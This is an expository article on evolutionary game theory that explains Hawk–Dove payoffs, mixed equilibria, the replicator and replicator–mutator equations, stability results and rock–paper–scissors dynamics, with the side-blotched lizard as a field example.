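# Replicator dynamics, evolutionarily stable strategies and invasion analysis

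## What does it mean for strategies to compete in a population?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of large populations whose members interact repeatedly, and in which the success of each strategy, or way of behaving, depends on how common the others are. It is mainly concerned with how the share of the population using each strategy changes. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) gives two possible causes of change: natural selection, which works through differences in birth and death rates, and simple decision rules that individuals apply without looking far ahead. Biologists built most of the theory in the 1970s. Economists followed, and researchers in sociology, computer science and transport planning now use closely related models.

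The theory grew out of a puzzle about animal fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers together but do not strike a rival who has turned away and exposed his flank. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species, since unlimited fighting would injure too many animals. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce such elaborate behavior. They found that restraint can benefit the individual animal because the benefit of fighting hard depends on how hard everyone else fights, a kind of situation that game theory already had the tools to analyze.

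### A game and its payoffs

In a symmetric two-player game, both players choose from the same finite list of pure strategies, and each player's payoff depends only on the two choices, not on who is player one. A single payoff matrix, A, therefore describes the whole game. The entry in row i and column j is the payoff from playing strategy i against strategy j.

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by 6. A Dove displays, and retreats at once if its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or be injured, so each has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = −2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove leaves unhurt with 0. Two Doves split the resource and get 1 each.

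| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

The entries measure changes in reproductive success relative to some baseline, so −2 means two fewer offspring than the animal would otherwise have had.

A best reply is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against a given opponent. Here the best reply to a Dove is Hawk (2 beats 1) and the best reply to a Hawk is Dove (0 beats −2). A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Hawk–Dove has two equilibria in pure strategies, and in each of them one animal plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) lists none, which is right only for symmetric equilibria.) Both require the animals to know which of them will play Hawk. Interchangeable animals that meet as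 strangers have no way to decide this, so the relevant equilibrium for such a population is a symmetric one, meaning a strategy that is a best reply to itself, which neither Hawk nor Dove is.

The way out is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy and leaves the choice on any occasion to chance. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may mix, and a symmetric game always has a symmetric one. For Hawk–Dove a few lines of algebra find it. Suppose the opponent plays Hawk with probability h. Then

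- Hawk earns −2h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 4h;
- Dove earns 0 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 − h.

If one of these payoffs were larger, a player who mixed could do better by always using the strategy that earns it, so a mixture can be a best reply only where the two payoffs are equal. Setting 2 − 4h = 1 − h gives h = 1/3. With a prize V and an injury cost C larger than V, the same steps give h = V/C, which is 2/6 here.

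At this equilibrium each animal expects a payoff of 2/3 per contest, whereas in a population of only Doves each would expect 1. An equilibrium therefore need not give the group its best result, as the game theorist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein stressed in the Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Against an opponent who plays Hawk one time in three, Hawk, Dove and every mixture of them earn 2/3, so all of them are best replies to the equilibrium mixture. This equilibrium is not strict, because a strict equilibrium is the only best reply to itself. John Harsanyi remarked at the same seminar that such ties make mixed equilibria potentially unstable, because a player loses nothing by drifting away from them.

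### From a player to a population

Now take a large population in which each animal uses one pure strategy all its life. The population state, x, is the list of shares that use each strategy, and the shares sum to one. If animals meet at random and a share h of them are Hawks, any animal has a chance h of meeting a Hawk, and the two payoff lines above hold without alteration. In general, strategy i earns on average

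(Ax)ᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ,

and the average over the whole population, written x·Ax, is the sum of these payoffs weighted by the shares. A population state is an equilibrium if no strategy in use earns less than some other strategy would. As Sandholm notes, under random matching this holds exactly when the same list of numbers, read as a mixed strategy, is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

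"One third Hawk" can therefore describe two different populations: one in which every animal randomises and fights in a third of its contests, or one in which a third of the animals always fight and the rest never do. In both, a randomly drawn opponent has a one-third chance of fighting. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described both readings and used the same mathematics for each, with the choice between them depending on the game.

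Maynard Smith and Price had found the same ambiguity in a contest where injury is impossible and whoever persists longer wins. No fixed persistence time is stable there, since a mutant prepared to hold out slightly longer than everyone else would always win. In the stable state, persistence times vary, and if the prize is worth v, the cost an animal is prepared to bear follows an exponential distribution with mean v. They concluded that the population must either contain genetically different animals in those proportions or consist of animals whose behaviour varies from contest to contest according to the same distribution.

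The equivalence has limits. An animal that randomises passes its whole set of probabilities to its young, whereas separate Hawks and Doves can multiply at different rates, which changes the mixture. The equivalence can also fail in small populations, because no animal meets itself. In a group of ten with three Hawks, each Hawk has two Hawks among its nine possible opponents and each Dove has three. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in a finite population of animals with fixed strategies. In games with two strategies, the mixed equilibria that have a counterpart are exactly the neutrally stable ones, in which no rare mutant does better than the residents.

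The larger change is in what game theorists assume about the players. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes classical game theory as concerning a rational individual who picks the option with the highest payoff, given that the others are doing the same. In the evolutionary version, each member of the population just has a strategy. Strategies with high payoffs spread because offspring inherit them or because others learn or copy them, and Hofbauer and Sigmund also allow for infection. A Hawk need not know the payoff matrix or that it is in a game. Strategies compete only in the sense that payoffs depend on each strategy's share of the population, the shares change with the payoffs, and any gain in one share must come from the others because the shares sum to one.

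### Origins

Nash himself had seen that his equilibrium did not need rational players. His doctoral thesis of 1950 contains what he called the mass-action interpretation, which the economist Jörgen Weibull quoted at length in the seminar. Nash imagined a population of participants for each position in the game, with chance deciding who plays whom. The participants learn from experience which pure strategies do well and use those, without needing to understand the game or reason in complicated ways. Nash argued that if the frequencies of the strategies are stable, only optimal strategies can be in use, so the frequencies form an equilibrium.

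The argument assumes that the frequencies are stable, so it describes a settled population without showing whether a population ever settles. It also had almost no readers. Harold Kuhn observed that the passage appears in none of Nash's other publications, and economists learned the rationalistic interpretation instead. According to Selten and Hammerstein, the mass-action view came naturally to biologists, who from the start thought of strategies as inherited programs of behaviour.

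Biologists reasoned this way before they had the vocabulary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species produce about as many males as females. When one sex is scarcer, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce the scarcer sex have more grandchildren, and the imbalance corrects itself. Richard Lewontin explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961.

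The 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and Price made the approach widely known through the notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is roughly a strategy that no rare mutant can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Maynard Smith had already written that if there was anything in the idea, "the credit should go to Dr Price and not to me" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*).

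They wrote computer programs for five strategies, rather than the two in the Hawk–Dove table, and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. A win scored 60 and a serious injury −100, with smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous attack, averaged 19.5, so Mice could invade. "Retaliator" fought conventionally but hit back when attacked. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy earned more than Retaliator, though Mouse earned the same.

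These results show that individual selection can favour restraint, which was the purpose of the exercise, but not that it always does. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that Hawk would become stable if a single dangerous move caused serious injury nine times in ten instead of one in ten.

Others had made claims about what happens to a population away from an ESS, and some had run simulations, but Taylor and Jonker knew of no systematic attempt to define the dynamics. They wrote down a differential equation in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named it the replicator equation.

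### Baseline assumptions and the two main questions

The basic models rest on four assumptions:

- **Very large population.** Chance fluctuations average out, and the shares can vary smoothly.
- **Random pairing.** The probability of meeting a given strategy equals its share of the population.
- **Faithful copying.** Offspring use exactly the strategy of their parent. Reproduction is asexual and there is no mutation, apart from the occasional newcomer whose fate is under study.
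- **Payoff counted as offspring.** A strategy's average payoff, plus a constant that is the same for all, is the rate at which its users multiply.

Most work in the field addresses one of two questions. One is whether a rare newcomer can spread. In a population of Doves, a single Hawk meets only Doves and earns 2 while the residents earn 1, so Hawks increase. In a population of Hawks, a single Dove earns 0 while the residents earn −2, so Doves increase. Each type can therefore invade a pure population of the other. Each test only requires comparing payoffs near one population state.

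The other question is how the shares change over time, which requires a rule of change as well as a table of payoffs. In Hawk–Dove, the direction of change is easy to see from the payoffs. When one in ten animals is a Hawk, Hawks earn 1.6 and Doves 0.9, so the share of Hawks rises. When six in ten are Hawks, Hawks earn −0.4 and Doves 0.4, so it falls. In both cases, the share of Hawks moves towards one third.

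The two questions have the same answer here, and Taylor and Jonker found that this is generally true in games with two pure strategies. With three strategies, the answers can differ. Taylor and Jonker constructed a game in which the population returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance, even though a small group of newcomers, mixing two of the three strategies in the right proportions, would on average earn more than the residents at that equilibrium.

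## How does the replicator equation turn payoffs into growth?

The replicator equation follows from counting heads. Let Nᵢ be the number of individuals that use strategy i and N the size of the whole population, so that xᵢ = Nᵢ/N. Under the faithful copying that Taylor and Jonker assumed, the number of users of a strategy changes only through their own births and deaths. Suppose that each user of strategy i adds to the population at the rate b + (Ax)ᵢ. The second term is its expected payoff, and b is a background rate: births minus deaths from causes that have nothing to do with the game. Then

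dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(b + (Ax)ᵢ).

Summing over the strategies gives the growth of the whole population,

dN/dt = N(b + x·Ax),

because x·Ax is the average payoff. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator. The share xᵢ therefore grows at the rate b + (Ax)ᵢ − (b + x·Ax), and multiplying by xᵢ gives the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

A strategy gains share when it earns more than the average. One that earns less loses share, but its numbers can still increase if the rest of the population is increasing faster. For any two strategies, the ratio of their shares, xᵢ/xⱼ, grows at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ. Sigmund (1984) calls this the quotient rule in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*.

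### Changes to the payoffs that make no difference

The background rate b cancels out. It may even vary with the season or with crowding, provided it is the same for every type at any given moment. The equation therefore holds whether the population is growing, steady or shrinking, and does not show which of these is happening.

Adding a constant to a whole column of A also changes nothing. If everyone earns k more whenever they meet strategy j, each strategy's expected payoff rises by kxⱼ, the average rises by the same amount, and the difference stays as it was. This makes it possible to simplify a payoff matrix. In Hawk–Dove, adding 2 to the Hawk column and subtracting 1 from the Dove column leaves zeros on the diagonal:

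| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 0 |

The shares move exactly as before, but the population's average payoff can differ. In the original game, a population of Doves was better off than a population at the mixed equilibrium. In the simplified game, the Doves earn 0, while the population at the mixed equilibrium still earns 2/3. We therefore cannot tell from the path of the shares alone whether evolution has made the animals better or worse off.

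Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed at which the strategies' shares change. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, show that this is still true if the multiplier depends on population size. For example, if animals meet more often as their numbers rise, payoffs accumulate faster for all, and the shares pass through the same sequence of states in less time.

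### Hawk–Dove worked through

With two strategies, the average payoff is a weighted mean of just two numbers, and the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of strategy 1 − payoff of strategy 2),

where x is the share of strategy 1. In Hawk–Dove the payoffs are 2 − 4h and 1 − h, so the share of Hawks changes at the rate

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 3h).

At h = 0.1 the average payoff is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the share of Hawks rises at 0.1 × (1.6 − 0.97) = 0.063 per unit of time. Growth slows as the Hawks' advantage shrinks, and the share takes about 3.9 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.3. The share does not change at h = 0, h = 1/3 or h = 1. Nearby shares move towards only one of these points, h = 1/3, and close to it the distance shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2/3 per unit of time.

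The average payoff in this game is 1 − 3h², so it falls as Hawks spread, even though the type with the higher payoff is always the one that increases its share. Bratus and colleagues derive that if each type's payoff were fixed, the average would rise at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population. At h = 0.1, this effect adds 0.044 per unit of time. But the extra Hawks also lower the payoff of everyone who meets them, which reduces the average by 0.082 per unit of time. Weibull (1998), in *What have we learned from evolutionary game theory so far?*, gives the prisoner's dilemma as another example. Defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators do, so the average payoff falls as a population of cooperators gradually turns to defection.

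### The three kinds of two-strategy game

Two numbers settle the fate of any two-strategy game. Let g₁ = A₁₂ − A₂₂ be the advantage of a rare user of strategy 1 in a population that uses strategy 2, and g₂ = A₂₁ − A₁₁ the advantage of a rare user of strategy 2 in the opposite case. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g₁(1 − x) − g₂x],

and if g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, there is a mixed rest point at x = g₁/(g₁ + g₂). Leaving aside ties, Hofbauer and Sigmund distinguish three outcomes.

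| Outcome | Signs | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance** | one positive, one negative | the strategy with the positive advantage takes over from any mixed start | Hawk–Dove with an injury cost of 1: g₁ = 1, g₂ = −0.5 |
| **Coexistence** | both positive | the shares approach the mixed rest point | Hawk–Dove with an injury cost of 6: g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2 |
| **Bistability** | both negative | the mixed rest point is a threshold, and the side on which the population starts decides which strategy wins | a coordination game: g₁ = −1, g₂ = −2 |

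In the coordination game, two users of strategy 1 earn 2 each, two users of strategy 2 earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The game's replicator equation is the Hawk–Dove equation with the sign reversed, so the share of the population using strategy 1 moves away from 1/3 instead of towards it. If that share starts below 1/3, everyone ends up using strategy 2 and earning 1 instead of 2.

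The two Hawk–Dove rows differ only in the payoff lost to injury. When that loss is smaller than the value of the prize, Hawk earns more than Dove even against other Hawks, so Hawk dominates instead of coexisting with Dove.

### Separate generations

The differential equation suits populations in which births and deaths happen all the time. For a species that breeds once and then dies, suppose that a user of strategy i leaves c + (Ax)ᵢ offspring, with c large enough to keep every such number positive. Dividing by the new total gives

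xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) × (c + (Ax)ᵢ)/(c + x·Ax),

so the change in one generation is xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)/(c + x·Ax). The numerator is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The background payoff c no longer cancels, and it now controls the size of the step. From h = 0.1, Hawks reach 0.116 in one generation if c = 3, and only 0.106 if c = 10. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, recover the differential equation by making the interval between generations, and with it the number of offspring per generation, shrink towards zero.

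With two strategies, both versions have the same long-run outcome. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that in Hawk–Dove games the population converges to the mixed equilibrium however long a generation lasts. The larger a strategy's share in one generation, the larger its share in the next, so a population below the equilibrium cannot jump over it.

The shares of three strategies can cycle around an equilibrium, and the size of the time step then affects the path they follow. In rock–paper–scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the three expected payoffs always sum to zero, and so does the population's average payoff. Under the differential equation, the product of the three shares therefore stays constant, and the population follows a closed loop. In the discrete version, each generation multiplies that product by three factors of the form 1 + (Ax)ᵢ/c. These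 factors are positive and have a mean of one, so their product is less than one unless they are all equal. Away from the equilibrium, the product of the shares therefore falls every generation, and the population spirals outwards until one strategy after another becomes very rare.

Taylor and Jonker found that the same overshooting can make even an evolutionarily stable strategy unstable in discrete time. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a larger c makes the discrete version behave more like the continuous one, as one would expect if it shortens the steps.

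Another discrete rule multiplies the rate xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax) by the length of the step and adds the result to the current share. *Evolution in generations* does not produce this rule, because the denominator is missing, but it is common in the literature. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) reports cycles and chaos under it with only two strategies when the payoffs are large enough. The differential equation needs at least four strategies for chaos. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos derive the rule from agents who imitate one another, and show that long steps make it chaotic if the equilibrium share lies between about 0.44 and 0.56. Chaos in a two-strategy model is therefore a reason to check which discrete rule the modeller used.

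### The link to ecology

Sigmund lists four fields that studied the replicator equation independently: population genetics, ecology, the theory of how self-copying molecules arose before life, and animal behaviour. Ecology is connected to it through the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of species that compete with or eat one another. In these equations, each species has its own basic growth rate, which the other species raise or lower in proportion to their densities.

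Josef Hofbauer showed in 1981 that a game with n strategies is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species. The translation measures each strategy relative to the last one, yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ. After a change in the speed of time, the ratios obey

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ), with rᵢ = Aᵢₙ − Aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − Aₙⱼ,

where the sum runs over the first n − 1 strategies.

For Hawk–Dove, y is the number of Hawks per Dove. By the quotient rule, y grows at the rate 1 − 3h, which equals (1 − 2y)/(1 + y). Dropping the positive factor 1/(1 + y), which affects only the speed, leaves dy/dt = y(1 − 2y). This is the logistic equation for a single species growing to the capacity of its habitat. The capacity here is half a Hawk per Dove, or one Hawk in three animals. Theorems about ecosystems therefore carry over to games, and vice versa.

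### Types that are missing

The replicator equation cannot introduce a new strategy, because the factor xᵢ keeps any strategy with a share of zero at zero, whatever payoff it would earn. A population made up entirely of Doves therefore stays that way, even though a single Hawk would earn a higher payoff than the Doves.

The replicator–mutator equation repairs this. Let fᵢ be the birth rate of type i, and let qⱼᵢ be the probability that an offspring of type j is of type i. Then

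dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼqⱼᵢ − xᵢφ,

where φ is the average birth rate. The sum collects the newborns of type i from parents of every type. If offspring always match their parents, the equation becomes the ordinary replicator equation again.

Suppose that Hawks and Doves have a background birth rate of 3 on top of their payoffs, and that one offspring in a hundred is of the other type. In a population of Doves, each with a birth rate of 3 + 1 = 4, Hawks now appear at a rate of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The equilibrium share of Hawks rises from 0.333 to about 0.35, because Doves are more common and so produce more mutants than Hawks. The background birth rate also no longer cancels out, since a population that breeds faster produces more mutants.

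*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) uses the version in which a mutant is equally likely to be any of the other types. *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Network II* calls uniform mutation the simplest and most unrealistic assumption, and proves that it does not shift an equilibrium where all types are equally common. Both versions fix the probabilities in advance, regardless of whether a change is useful, so they poorly describe changes aimed at better performance, such as the fine-tuning of an AI model.

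### What the derivation requires of reproduction

Hofbauer and Sigmund note that clonal inheritance, the first requirement, holds only for very simple organisms. In sexual species, an animal's behaviour may depend on genes from both parents and need not resemble either parent's. Sigmund defends the simpler model by arguing that its essential features survive in many important sexual examples, and that too little was known about the genetics of behaviour to justify anything more elaborate. The equation can also apply to genes. If each pair of variants of a gene gives its carrier a fixed chance of survival, and mating is random, the shares of the variants follow a replicator equation.

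The replicator equation also requires the number of offspring to be directly proportional to payoff. If an animal that wins twice as much food raises only slightly more young, the payoffs in the matrix must be numbers of young, not amounts of food. Taylor and Jonker chose this rule for its simplicity and warned that other relationships between fitness and growth might change the conclusions about stability.

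If the background death rate differs between types, the payoff matrix must include the difference. For example, if Hawks die of other causes at a rate 0.5 higher than Doves, subtracting 0.5 from both entries in the Hawk row gives dh/dt = h(1 − h)(0.5 − 3h), and the equilibrium falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Adding a positive constant to a row favours that strategy over the others, unlike adding one to a column, which affects all strategies equally.

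Finally, the derivation leaves out chance. A lone Hawk among Doves may die before it breeds, but the equation doesn't include that possibility. It also treats shares as continuous quantities that can recover from any positive value, even 0.003, which in a population of 100 would be three tenths of one animal.

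## Where does the replicator dynamic lead?

In Hawk–Dove, the shares approach a Nash equilibrium and stay there. Four results, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, describe how far this holds in other games. They concern rest points, the states at which no share changes. Under the replicator equation, a state is a rest point if all strategies in use earn the same payoff.

### The folk theorem

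Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At an equilibrium, no strategy in use earns less than another would, so all the strategies in use earn the average payoff and have zero growth rates. Missing strategies stay missing. But some rest points are not equilibria. For example, a population of only Doves is at rest only because it contains no Hawks.

Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so the population returns to it after any small disturbance. A strict equilibrium consists of one pure strategy, because the strategies in a mixed equilibrium earn equal payoffs. That strategy earns more than any other at the equilibrium and, because payoffs vary smoothly with the shares, at nearby states too. By the quotient rule, every other strategy's share then shrinks exponentially relative to it. An asymptotically stable equilibrium need not be strict, however. In Hawk–Dove, the equilibrium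 with one third Hawks is asymptotically stable but not strict.

If a path starts with all types present and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some strategy would earn more than the average at the limit, by a margin m. Once the path was close enough, that strategy's share would grow at a rate of at least m/2 forever, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed one. Some Nash equilibria, however, are not the limit of any such path. In one example, every encounter pays 1, except that strategy 1 earns 0 against strategy 2. A population using only strategy 1 is at a Nash equilibrium, because a newcomer with strategy 2 would also earn 1. But once strategy 2 has any positive share, it earns more than strategy 1, and the population moves away from the equilibrium.

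Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, where "stable" means that paths starting close enough to the point stay close, whether or not they return to it. At a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy absent from the population would earn more than the average. Even if it enters at a tiny share, it grows exponentially until the population is no longer near the rest point. A Nash equilibrium can still be unstable. In the coordination game of the previous section, the state in which one third of the population uses strategy 1 is an equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance moves the population further away.

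The arguments about limits and stability both depend on the difference between the payoff a missing strategy would earn and the average payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that this difference is the exponential rate at which the strategy grows while it is rare, and that a rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no missing strategy has a positive rate.

They also use the dynamics to prove that every game has a symmetric equilibrium. Suppose immigrants of each of the n types enter the population at a small rate ε. No type can then die out, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees a rest point at which all types are present. At that point no strategy earns more than nε above the average. As ε shrinks to zero, so does this margin, and a limit of these rest points is a Nash equilibrium.

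### Rock–paper–scissors

The folk theorem does not guarantee that a path converges. The standard counterexample is rock–paper–scissors, here with a payoff of b for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | b |
| **Paper** | b | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | b | 0 |

For any positive b, the only Nash equilibrium has all three strategies at one third. Whether the population goes there can be read from the product of the shares, rps. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and it is zero when any strategy is missing. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three shares. The three payoffs always sum to b − 1, and the average payoff is (b − 1)(rp + ps + sr), so the product grows at the rate

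(b − 1)(1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)) = ½(b − 1)[(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²].

The square bracket is positive unless the shares are equal. Everything therefore depends on whether b is larger than 1.

If b is greater than 1, the product of the shares rises until they are equal, and the population spirals inwards. With b = 2, a circuit close to the equilibrium takes about 7.3 units of time and reduces the distance from it by 70 per cent. If b = 1, the population follows a closed loop, as in the previous section, and stays on it until a disturbance moves it to another. If b is less than 1, the population spirals outwards from any start except the equilibrium.

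Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by E. C. Zeeman for games in which the three wins and the three losses differ in size. The spiral is inward exactly when the product of the three win payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses. Equivalently, once each strategy's payoff against itself is set to zero, the spiral is inward exactly when the average payoff at the equilibrium is positive.

The outward spiral has no final state. Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate it with b = 0.55. Near the equilibrium, each circuit takes about 14 units of time and almost triples the distance from the equilibrium. Eventually the population spends most of its time close to one pure state or another. When nearly everyone plays Rock, Paper's share grows at a rate of 0.55, while Scissors' share shrinks at a rate of 1. If this lasts for a time T, Scissors' share falls to roughly e⁻ᵀ. Paper then takes over, and Scissors,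 now growing at a rate of 0.55, takes T/0.55 to become common again. Each stay near a pure state is therefore about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

During a stay of 10 time units, the losing strategy falls to about one individual in 22,000. During the next stay, of 18 units, the losing strategy falls to about one in 80 million. No real population can follow this path for long. If Scissors dies out while Rock is common, Paper takes over for good. The game's only Nash equilibrium describes neither the endless cycle in the equation nor the likely outcome among real animals.

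### What the averages hide

A biologist who counted the three types every year and averaged the counts might still find one third of each. When b exceeds 1, the averages approach one third because the shares themselves do. When b = 1, the shares follow closed loops, and their averages over a full loop are exactly one third. Each share returns to its starting value after a loop, so its average growth rate is zero, which means the three strategies earned the same on average. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the strategies would also earn the same in a population whose shares equalled the time averages, and they earn the same only when all three shares are equal.

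The argument breaks down when b is less than 1, because the rare strategies keep falling to new lows and their average growth rates do not tend to zero. The strategies' average shares never settle. With b = 0.55, Rock accounts for about 54 per cent of the elapsed time at the end of each of its stays, but only 16 per cent just before the next one. In the long run, the three average shares trace out a triangle around the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund find that a population whose members switch to best replies follows the same triangle.

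### Four or more strategies

The shares of three strategies sum to one, so the state moves on a flat triangle, where paths cannot cross, and this limits the patterns they can form. Apart from exceptional payoff matrices, Hofbauer and Sigmund count 33 possible patterns for three strategies, none of which contains an isolated loop that attracts nearby paths. With four strategies, the state moves in three dimensions, where paths can wind around one another and attracting loops are possible. Numerical simulations of some of these games show chaos, in which the shares fluctuate without repeating and two populations that start almost alike soon differ completely. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a full classification out of reach.

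Long-run averages may still be predictable. A game is permanent if, whenever all types are present at the start, every share eventually stays above some fixed positive level. A permanent game has exactly one rest point with all types present, and the time averages along every path that starts with all types present converge to it, even if the path is chaotic. If a game has no rest point with all types present, every path approaches the edge of the state space, where at least one type is close to extinction.

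The hypercycle is a model of early self-copying molecules in which each type helps the next to copy itself, and the last helps the first. Bratus and colleagues show that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable with up to four types and unstable with five or more. The larger hypercycles therefore keep fluctuating, but they are permanent, meaning that no type dies out.

### When selection makes everyone worse off

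Even a path that converges can be bad for the population, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator −1. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x − 1 and defectors 3x, so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x), and the average payoff is 2x.

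The average payoff falls continuously until nobody cooperates. Starting from 99 per cent cooperators, it drops from 1.98 to 1 after 4.6 units of time, and to 0.02 after 9.2. A defector keeps 1 unit of payoff by withholding help that would have given its partner 3, but only the defector's gain affects how fast defectors multiply.

This cannot happen in a game of common interest, where the two players in an encounter always receive the same payoff, so that Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ. As the shares change, the average payoff x·Ax changes both because the mix of strategies in use changes and because those strategies meet a different mix of opponents. Since the matrix is symmetric, each effect raises the average at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population, so the average rises at twice that variance. It stops rising only at a rest point, where all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. Cycles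 are therefore impossible, since the average would have to return to an earlier, lower value.

The population may still miss the best outcome. In the coordination game, which is a game of common interest, the average payoff rises from 0.72 to only 1 when 20 per cent of the population starts with strategy 1. Bratus and colleagues describe the same pattern among molecules that help only their own type, with strength kᵢ for type i. The type with the largest initial kᵢxᵢ takes over, so a strong type that starts out rare can lose to a weaker one. In general, the asymptotically stable states of a common-interest game are the strict local maxima of the average payoff, and the starting point determines which of them the population reaches.

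Genes meet the condition in the simple survival model from the previous section. Two variants in the same animal live or die together, so the payoff matrix is symmetric and average survival never falls. This result is one reading of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Bratus and colleagues note that Fisher did not formulate the theorem rigorously, and that average fitness can fall in more complex replicator systems.

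### Lizards

The best-known case of rock–paper–scissors in the wild is the side-blotched lizard of California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. According to The New York Times (2026), orange males fight for large territories and guard as many as six females. Blue males guard one or two and help each other against orange rivals. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females guarded by other males. Orange males take females from blue males, but they lose matings to yellow males because they have too much ground to watch. Blue males usually chase yellow males off.

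Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively modelled this system in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), using payoffs estimated from field data. The model predicted oscillations, and the shares of the three colours did oscillate over six years of observation. Each colour could invade another when rare and could be invaded when common. Later work put the length of a cycle at four to five years, so the observations covered little more than one cycle. Bleay, Comendant and Sinervo reported experimental support in *An experimental test of frequency-dependent selection on male mating strategy* (2007). They altered the mix of colours in six wild populations, identified the fathers of the young with nine genetic markers, and found that each strategy's success depended on how common the colours were.

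The cycles could come from an inward spiral that something keeps disturbing, or from paths like those at b = 1 or below. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, tried to find out which by fitting a discrete replicator equation to annual counts. Their records began in 1990 for one natural population and in 2000 for three rocky outcrops that biologists had stocked with different mixtures of colours. On the outcrop where orange was most common at the start, for example, it made up 52 per cent of the colour genes.

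The estimated best replies formed the expected cycle, but each colour did worst against itself, which pulls the population strongly towards a mixture. Under average conditions, the model predicts that the population will spiral quickly inward to about 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow, taking at most five to eight years even from extreme starts. Friedman and colleagues attribute the persistent oscillations to temperature and population density, which shift the equilibrium from year to year. In many years, one of the colours was absent from the equilibrium. Shared weather would also explain why the four populations, which started out of step, were cycling roughly together within a decade.

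More recent genetic work undermines these models' assumption that each colour has its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the DNA of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found that a single region distinguished the two colours. All the orange males had two copies of one variant, and 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of the other. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and 16 of the 20 tested carried the blue one. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns yellow if he fails to win a territory. In fourteen years of surveys, blue and yellow tended to be common in the same years, which fits this account. If three variants were competing, each should push the others' shares down.

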